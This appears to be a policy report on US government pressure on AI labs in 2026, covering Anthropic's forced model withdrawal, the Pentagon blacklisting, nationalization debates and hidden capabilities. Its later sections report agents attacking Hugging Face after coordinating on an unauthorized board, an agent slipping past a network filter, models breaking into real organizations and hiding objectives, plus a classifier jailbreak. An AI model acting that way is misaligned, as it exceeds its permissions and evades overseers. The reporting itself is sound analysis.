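Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its promises. He didn't say what would count as a change of circumstances, and Anthropic has no right to a hearing or an appeal. The promise that matters most for a lab's independence is to work with the government on releasing future models. The published wording gives officials no explicit veto, but the threat of another order could have much the same effect. Alberto, a newsletter writer, goes further in *Fable is Back*, taking the promise to mean that the government now stands between AI companies and their customers.

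Anthropic said that, as its side of the bargain, it will give officials early access to any new model that significantly advances AI capabilities that matter for national security, along with the model's safeguards, and its engineers will help officials run tests. It will also tell the government about serious jailbreaks, show it reports on hackers before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had already been cooperating with testers for nearly two years. But it had to agree to show officials more than before, and this gave the government a better view of its next models.

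Anthropic lost sales of its best model for almost three weeks, shortly after it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. The new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work, which many customers pay for. Lawyers at Spencer Fane advised businesses to consider requiring their AI suppliers to show that customers could switch to another model if the government shut one down. Doing so could make customers less dependent on Anthropic for years.

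Relations with the administration recovered within about two months. On 1 September Lutnick said in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) that "we trust Anthropic" and that the company had "done what we asked". Tom Brown, a co-founder, had become more prominent in dealing with officials. Lutnick had addressed the order of 12 June to Amodei, but he sent Brown the later letters that eased and then lifted it. Brown also publicly praised a post by Trump about data centres. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, although the company was still fighting a separate designation. Anthropic regained most of what it had lost, partly by giving the government more access and partly by being friendlier to it.

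### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went through a gentler version of this in June. Before launching GPT-5.6, it showed officials its plans and what the model could do, and they asked it to start with a small group of customers. From 26 June, OpenAI let around 20 organizations use the model, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company shared the names of possible customers with the government, which gave feedback on them. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees this was the fastest route to a wide release.

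OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after saying the government had approved the release. Fortune (2026) quotes Altman calling the talks a "collaborative back and forth". The public launch came 13 days after the limited one, a shorter delay than Anthropic's suspension, and OpenAI never had to take a product away from paying customers. But the company said it didn't want this kind of government approval to become normal.

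OpenAI sorts its models' hacking abilities into levels defined in its Preparedness Framework. The highest, "Critical", roughly means that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during development. It said that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 did not reach this level. When the company tested the model on the Firefox and Chrome web browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce one that worked (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

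OpenAI was less sure about its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). Astra was still an internal model, so no customer could have jailbroken it and told the government. OpenAI could have kept this from the public for several more weeks.

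On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing Astra, starting with a limited number of organizations. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

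Commerce announced no controls on Astra. Letters like the one to Anthropic are private, but customers would have noticed one that took a leading model offline. OpenAI lost some time and some sales to security professionals, but it still chose when to launch the model. The two companies disclosed similar dangers and fared very differently, but OpenAI had better relations with the administration than Anthropic had in June, and by August officials had a few months' practice with models of this kind.

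A later test offers a rough comparison with Amazon's report. On 28 September, Britain's AI Security Institute published results from an early version of Astra. In 29% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, The Next Web, September 2026). These results are arguably more worrying than a few flaws that weaker models can also find, but the testers had turned off OpenAI's classifiers, so the test did not show that an ordinary customer could get around them. Astra was still on sale in early October.

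### Did openness bring the controls?

The writer Rohit Krishnan has argued that Anthropic invited the ban by making such strong claims about its models' abilities. In April, Anthropic said Mythos could find flaws in every major operating system, and two months later it sold the public a model with the same underlying abilities. An official who believed the April announcement would be alarmed to hear that someone had bypassed the public model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but the government took no action against it. If Anthropic had described Mythos as an ordinary improvement, Amazon's report would probably have caused less panic.

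Anthropic made its most alarming claims on 7 April, but the government ordered nothing for 66 days. During that time officials sought access to the model, tested its successor and let Anthropic launch it. They then acted within a day of hearing from Amazon, a competitor. This timing suggests that the immediate cause was Amazon's report and an argument about how serious it was, and that Anthropic's claims mattered mainly because they made officials readier to believe the worst.

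Anthropic also probably could not have avoided the order by playing down its model. It had to tell software maintainers about the flaws it found, and dozens of organizations were using Mythos to look for more. Government testers would have seen what Fable 5 could do anyway. If Amazon had then discovered hacking abilities that Anthropic had denied, officials would have had better grounds for a shutdown than they had in June. A different response on 12 June could more plausibly have helped, such as withdrawing Fable for a few days while the two sides examined the report. OpenAI accepted a similar request that month and had its model on general sale two weeks later.

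Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which complicates both explanations. Just Security notes that the dispute led some observers to suspect the administration of singling the company out, and the government has never explained why it didn't restrict similar models. Only one lab has faced such an order, so nobody can separate the effect of its claims from that of its politics. An executive at another company might reasonably conclude that staying on good terms with the administration matters more than how much the company discloses.

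### Did labs become less open afterwards?

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and later criticized it, claimed that labs froze their releases in June. He also described the government's approach since Mythos as an informal licensing system with no consistent rules, which would give companies a reason to delay releases. The release dates support his claim of a freeze only for a short period.

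| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to around 20 organizations; Commerce allows a limited return of Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |

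Neither company released a new flagship model in the two weeks after the order, and the public waited almost four weeks for one. By early July, however, Anthropic's *Newsroom* listed a smaller new model, Claude Sonnet 5, next to the news that Fable was coming back. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, as 9to5Mac reported, and later Fable 5.2. The freeze that Ball describes was at most a short delay. OpenAI says it staggered its launch at the government's request, so the delay doesn't show that the company was trying to avoid attention.

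Competition seems to have ended the caution quickly. Anthropic had planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions and charge for each use, because it was short of computing power. In July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thinks GPT-5.6 left Anthropic little choice, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. At the time, a lab that withheld its best model for fear of the government would have been losing customers to its rivals.

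Labs can also keep disclosing capabilities to the government during a pause in releases. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials while the public waited for it, and Anthropic promised them earlier access to its future models. The government probably knew more about both companies' best systems in July than it had in May. The public may have learned less, since the two companies now settled more safety questions in private talks, and Anthropic's exact commitments remain undisclosed.

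OpenAI's statement of 7 August is the best evidence that the June episode did not make labs secretive. Eight weeks after the government shut down a competitor's best model over a hacking risk, OpenAI volunteered that its own unreleased model might pose a greater one. But OpenAI is only one company, and labs that decided to keep quiet after June would have left no public record of it, so the public disclosures are bound to look more reassuring than the full picture.

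Labs may have learned from the June order to be more careful about releasing models than about disclosing what the models can do. Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5 because Anthropic was selling it. If Anthropic had used the model only inside the company, no customer could have found a bypass, and Anthropic would have had no public product to lose. A lab that drew this lesson could still brief officials on its best model, as OpenAI did, or tell nobody.

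At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could force the next lab to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary process. That is a serious threat to a lab that wants to sell its model. A licence requirement could even affect an internal model by stopping the lab's foreign employees from using it, but officials can only restrict an internal model if they know it exists.

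## Why do labs advertise their importance to national security?

An AI lab depends on the government for things it can't easily get elsewhere, such as permits for data centres, favourable rules on chips and work on secret projects. Officials give these more readily to a company they think the country needs, so a lab stresses how much its models matter to national security in order to gain more from disclosing its progress. Doing so also gives the government a reason to nationalize the lab.

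### What the labs gain

The Defense Department signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI a month later. Each agreement set a limit of $200 million without promising to spend it, and even the full amount would be small for companies of this size. Their standing with other customers is probably worth more to them. Anthropic says its later exclusion from military work cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. No court has checked that estimate.

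Anthropic had the earliest start. The Pentagon began using its Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A supplier has to pass security reviews before its software can go on a classified network, so a company that gets in early has few competitors there. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model".

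The other three companies have since caught up. GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified chatbot platform, started with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and had added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok by the end of August 2026. ChatGPT and Grok also run in Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that the military uses in its operations. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's claim that Maven's users liked the new ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had a dispute with Anthropic to justify, so his account isn't neutral.

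The military may depend on these models less than the labs suggest. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. GenAI.mil didn't let users connect a model to their email or build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

Labs have also cited national security to argue for more electricity and faster permits. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners went to the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. OpenAI presented it as a strategic capability that would help protect the United States and its allies, and President Trump offered to use emergency declarations to speed it up. Two months later, Anthropic urged the White House to add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 and to issue permits faster. In July, Trump signed an order that sped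 up federal permits for large data centres and opened federal land to them. Cloud companies wanted the same changes, so it is hard to say how much the labs' arguments contributed.

OpenAI used a similar argument against state regulation. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with federal officials, and presented this as part of keeping the country's lead over China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Appeals to national security seem to work better on the White House than on Congress.

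Appeals to national security can also hold back competitors, though not reliably. Anthropic has pressed for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would slow Chinese labs. In December 2025, Trump nevertheless allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Among American labs, the government's favour can shift business, as when OpenAI and xAI took over Claude's work in Maven.

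Being useful may even protect a lab from the government. For example, other agencies sought Anthropic's Mythos model despite the Pentagon's blacklisting. Michael, one of the main defenders of the blacklisting, told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### The race with China

Many of these requests rest on the claim that China will take the lead if American labs don't get what they need. The *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pitched US intelligence officials in 2017 by citing a Chinese effort to build AGI. China did publish a national AI plan in July 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it was a broad industrial policy, not a crash programme to build AGI. The meetings were private, so outsiders can't easily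 check what Altman said or what evidence he had. If he overstated the threat, he risked little, because OpenAI was then a small nonprofit with no commercial product and nothing that a government would want to seize.

A lab with a valuable model has to advertise its importance to national security more carefully. Officials have no reason to hurry if Chinese labs are far behind, but the American lab is harder to present as irreplaceable if they have almost caught up. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes officials' growing concern that Chinese open-source models were nearly as capable as some leading American systems and much cheaper. A lab could cite this concern when asking for help, but an official could also conclude that the lab was charging too much.

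A lab that persuades officials the race is real can't choose how they respond. Officials might offer the long contracts that the U.S.-China commission recommended, which most labs would welcome, or set up the merged project that Aschenbrenner expects.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had as much reason as any lab to think that its usefulness would protect it, since for a time the military had no alternative to Claude on its classified systems. But the company wanted to limit how the military used the model, and negotiations over those limits broke down in early 2026.

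Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says that the company asked for two exceptions to the lawful use of Claude: the mass domestic surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person making the decision. The company says it supports every other lawful use for national security. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, because the government can legally buy detailed records about Americans, which AI could combine into a picture of almost anyone's life.

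The Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon's defenders argue that Congress and the courts should decide what the military may do, and that a commander can't rely on a supplier who may object mid-operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

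The two sides also disagree about how far Anthropic's limits went. Freedom Bunker quotes Michael telling CNBC in November that the company's terms of service barred battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits would affect far more of the Pentagon's work than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. He may have meant the company's standard terms rather than those it offered the Pentagon.

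In February the Pentagon threatened to blacklist Anthropic and to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to obtain Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because using the DPA implies that Claude is essential to national defence, while blacklisting implies that it is a danger. The government never carried out the DPA threat.

On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials had normally kept for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. Taken literally, the ban would have threatened Anthropic's supply of computing power, because Amazon and Google, which provide much of it, also sell to the Pentagon.

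Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about them the next day. A defence official confirmed the designation to the press on 5 March (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only customers who used Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

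The Pentagon kept using Claude after calling it a risk, including to support American operations in the Iran war, which began within days of the break. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and the department set a deadline of 30 September for the rest. Replacing a single supplier took about seven months, which shows the military did depend on Anthropic. But the dependence delayed the government's decision and didn't reverse it.

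Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Title 10 designation | Procurement designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who could pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
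| Main ruling | 27 August: strikes down the designation | 25 September: upholds it, two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its views. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she also found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

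The appeals judges had sounded more sympathetic to the government from the start. When they refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. In September the court ruled that it was enough for the defence secretary's judgment to be reasonable. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate in combat (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)).

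The main legal question was whether a supplier must intend harm. The procurement law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" here also means to do so maliciously. Judge Karen Henderson agreed in her dissent, but the majority did not. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after installation, but the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They also held Anthropic's stated concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy against it.

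The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect every lab. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority saw a risk in how Anthropic trains Claude, because the training could limit military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. All the leading labs train their models to refuse some requests, so a defence secretary who disliked a refusal could use the same law against any of them, even one that had signed the contract he wanted. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the law could also apply to a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without enough protection.

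Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The dissent and the conflict with the San Francisco ruling also help Anthropic.

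### Does partnership protect a lab that sets limits?

Anthropic had served the military for about two years and let government testers examine its models, but the Pentagon still blacklisted it within weeks of the dispute becoming serious. The partnership did not protect Anthropic's right to set terms. Anthropic's importance gave it some protection afterwards, since other agencies sought access to Mythos and the government did not try to take over the company.

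The blacklisting also did less damage than Hegseth's first announcement suggested. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul. The shares closed 17% above the offer price. By the next morning they had lost most of that gain, and Michael went on television to say that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Officials can now affect a lab by talking about it in public, because investors can sell its shares within seconds.

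OpenAI offers the closest comparison, because it says that its contracts contain similar limits. Its statement of principles, published on 8 July, rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon seems to have accepted OpenAI's limits because it could interpret them itself, and rejected Anthropic's because the supplier could enforce them. The terms OpenAI published when it signed its classified deal in February allowed all lawful purposes, and barred the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own where law or department policy already required human control. Anthropic wanted bans that would hold even if the law or the policy changed.

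Michael responded by seeking several models, so that the department would never again depend on one company and because the leading lab may change every month. Having alternatives makes it easier for the Pentagon to punish a lab that refuses its terms, but it also gives officials less reason to seize that lab, since they can buy from a competitor. A competitor that accepts the Pentagon's terms may therefore be a lab's best protection against compulsion. If every lab refused the same uses, the threat of seizure would be greater, because the Pentagon would have no other supplier.

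### OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake

OpenAI has tried to make the government a part-owner as well as a customer. On 2 July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Altman had suggested giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Other leading developers, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, would also give up 5%, although it was unclear whether they would agree. A public fund would hold the shares, much like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which holds money from the state's oil and pays residents a yearly dividend (The News International's *OpenAI seeks to hand Trump administration a 5% stake under new proposal*).

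Altman's stated reason was that a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI with the public. He may also have wanted to prevent harsher government action. The offer became public two weeks after Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his bill to take half of each large AI company, and a day after Anthropic restored the Fable 5 model that the government had forced it to withdraw. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) linked the offer to rising political pressure. However, Altman had first raised the idea with the Trump administration in early 2025, so neither event can have prompted it originally.

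In the earlier model, a lab worth 100 has a 20% chance of losing 60% of its value, so the owners' stake is worth 88 on average. After giving away 5%, OpenAI's owners would hold 95 before accounting for the risk of a takeover. The gift would pay off as insurance only if it cut that risk to about 12% or less. If they thought the original risk was below about 8%, the gift would cost more than it saved even if it removed the risk completely. So OpenAI's leaders either think the risk is substantial or, perhaps more likely, expect the gift to bring other benefits, such as goodwill with voters and easier permits.

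A government stake in a lab could restrain officials in a way that ordinary lobbying can't. If the government had owned 5% of Anthropic at its May valuation, the stake would have been worth about $48 billion. Commerce would have been damaging a public investment when it forced the company to turn off its best models, so officials might have spent longer on Amazon's report before acting. But the same interest could make them too lenient with a dangerous model, as Kalash warns.

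Trump has called such stakes "a beautiful thing" that would make Americans "partners in this revolution". But the government may later want more than a small stake, as his regret over the size of the Intel stake suggests. OpenAI would also be giving up shares without a binding promise in return, so an administration that disliked the company could keep the shares and still restrict its models.

### Does advertising make a takeover more likely?

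Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, thinks labs risk nationalization if they refuse to work with the military. During the dispute with Anthropic, he told an investors' conference that if technology companies expect to take everyone's office jobs and also reject the military, the government will nationalize their technology. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, called this a "good point", according to Futurism. Karp argues that a company that makes enemies of both workers and soldiers will have nobody to defend it. He is not a neutral observer, because Palantir sells software to the military and builds other companies' models into it.

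David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, instead blames comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons for leading to nationalization. A lab that makes the comparison gives officials a reason to treat its models like nuclear weapons, which no private company may own. Ackerman came close to this conclusion when he called for confiscating the companies. Sacks also has an interest in the matter, as a technology investor who favours light regulation and has accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to get rules that suit it.

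Karp and Sacks could both be right, because Karp is talking about what a lab does and Sacks about how it describes its technology. Anthropic did both of the things they warn against, so it's unclear from its experience which mattered more. The judges who heard its lawsuits disagreed on almost the same point. Lin found that officials were punishing the company for its public statements, while the appeals majority found that they were reacting to its refusal of contract terms. If the majority is right, Karp's explanation fits better.

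OpenAI's experience also supports Karp's view. In 2023 its leaders proposed an international body for superintelligence like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and in 2026 they disclosed the hacking risk of GPT-6 Astra. Neither step led to any known controls, and the military kept buying from the company. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's wording, which probably mattered more to officials than the nuclear comparison.

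Some evidence supports Sacks as well. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, and pointed to the company's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Anthropic itself warned in its IPO prospectus that its position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, and Nolan (2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) counts possible nationalization among the most striking. Companies list remote dangers in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the mention doesn't show that Anthropic thinks a takeover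 is likely.

Neither theory has yet correctly predicted a nationalization. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by dropping it as a supplier, which is closer to the opposite of nationalizing it. The DPA threat came closest to what Karp described. The journalist Kevin Roose said on his podcast that the episode might be an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

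A lab could try to follow both men's advice by stressing how useful a model is to the military and saying little about how dangerous it is. This is hard to do for the capabilities that interest officials most. The Treasury, for example, valued and feared Mythos for the same reason. A lab could avoid this problem through selective disclosure, describing such a model modestly in public while showing the agencies what it can really do.

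## Have labs hidden capability from governments, and was fear of a takeover the reason?

Frontier labs have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they don't deny it. US agencies see some of these models early, through tests and briefings, but have no general right to see the rest. No public document shows that a lab withheld a capability because it feared a takeover. There is better evidence that labs hold models back because of safety, competition and the cost of computing. Two labs have also published some of the facts that a lab afraid of its government would most want to hide.

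### How far ahead are the models inside the labs?

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before public release, while staff test, refine and often use them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. The company released GPT-5 that August but planned to keep the mathematics model back for months.

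Outsiders got another look that July when an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Many were probably versions of the same few systems, so the number is little evidence of how far ahead the best one was.

In 2026 OpenAI again withheld a model while advertising what it could do, this time in mathematics. In September it claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, using a model that no customer could buy. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model, which it described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mathematicians can check much of this evidence without access to the model,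 but they can't see how often it failed or what each proof cost.

A lab rarely announces when it started using a model, so public dates give only a minimum for the gap between internal use and release. OpenAI discussed the hacking risk of GPT-6 Astra on 7 August and gave the model to its first customers on 3 September, 27 days later. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the public got similar abilities, behind strong safeguards, when Fable 5 came out nine weeks later. Anthropic must have been using Mythos for a few weeks before the announcement, because the model had already found thousands of software flaws. The gap was therefore about three months, the low end of Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine.

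A gap of a given length hides more than it used to. AI Frontiers cited an estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. If progress were perfectly smooth, a lab's internal model could handle tasks longer than its public model could by these factors:

| Gap between internal use and release | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
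|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Nine months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |

Real progress comes in jumps, so the difference could be much larger just after a lab finishes training a model and close to nothing just before.

Labs don't release every model they build, and the public learned about one abandoned model from the press. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests. By the end of November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI.

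### What officials can see

In August 2025, AI Frontiers described policymakers as "flying blind". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models for national security risks, but the tests were voluntary and took place shortly before launch. The magazine called for the center to test models earlier in their development, and for the government to require reports on internal models and how companies use them.

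Officials got more access to AI models in 2026. OpenAI showed them GPT-5.6 before its launch, and Anthropic promised early access to future models after the dispute over Fable 5. But most of these arrangements apply only when a lab plans to release a model, so they don't cover one built only for the lab's own researchers. OpenAI's mathematics model was such a model in October. Officials could read the manuscripts like anyone else, but no federal rule required OpenAI to let them test the model.

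Military contracts don't fill this gap either. According to SoylentNews, a forum that reposts press coverage, Altman defended OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon in a public question session. During the session, a developer asked Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, whether its government contracts would compel it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. "No," she replied. "We control which models we deploy." OpenAI could still brief the Pentagon on such a model, but it was claiming the right to decide whether to provide access.

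Outside evaluators who work inside a lab could see a model long before its launch. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September, and Altman promised OpenAI would too. In November, Zvi described OpenAI's new evaluators as only "somewhat embedded". These evaluators are not government officials, so what the government learns from them depends on what their agreements let them share.

Officials may also know little because the lab itself does, so a lab that told them everything it knew could still leave them with the wrong idea of what a model can do. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, Anthropic warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Nolan reports that the company said its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline as a result". Anthropic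 also told investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### What labs have volunteered

Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research AI does, the information a lab afraid of a takeover would most want to hide. In *When AI builds itself*, it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

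OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. The intern still needs a lot of supervision. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

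Both labs chose what to measure and did the measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26% figure. They also had reasons to want high numbers. Amodei published an essay that September calling for the industry to slow down, and rapid automation supports his case. It also appeals to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would improve their own successors, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. These disclosures are good evidence that the labs were not hiding the trend, but weaker evidence that they revealed everything, since neither figure shows how much faster the research is going.

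Labs have also reported incidents that made them look bad. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, disclosed that someone had attacked it. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it during a hacking test. OpenAI published a technical report 37 days after that, on 26 August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published on the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorized board. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, but OpenAI still gave officials a frightening account of what its agents could do together.

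OpenAI reported a smaller incident much faster. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI described this publicly within five days. It also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. Those tests went back to April, so some of the organizations may have waited months for an explanation, though Anthropic may not have known sooner.

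Australia also received late notice that an AI agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. The delay mattered because a government can't check for stolen records or fix a security flaw until it knows about an intrusion. But the late notice concerned an incident rather than a hidden capability, as labs were openly discussing how good their agents were at hacking at the time. Fear of a takeover is also an unlikely reason for the delay, since Australia can't nationalize an American lab. A lab might worry that Australian officials would tell Washington, but embarrassment, legal advice or a slow investigation would explain the delay more simply.

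### Why a lab might keep a model back

These motives lead to different behaviour, particularly towards the agencies.

| Reason for withholding | Would the agencies know? | What else we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes, often before the public | The lab releases the model once it has safeguards, or drops it |
| Computing cost | Yes, since there is nothing to hide | The lab talks about the model and rations it or charges a lot |
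| Protection from copying | Yes, if the lab trusts them to keep it safe | The lab shows results but limits who can use the model |
| Competition | Perhaps, in confidence | The lab's own researchers use the model heavily |
| Legal exposure | Only what the law requires | Reports of incidents come late and in careful wording |
| Fear of a takeover | No, or last of all | The lab avoids government tests or understates its results |

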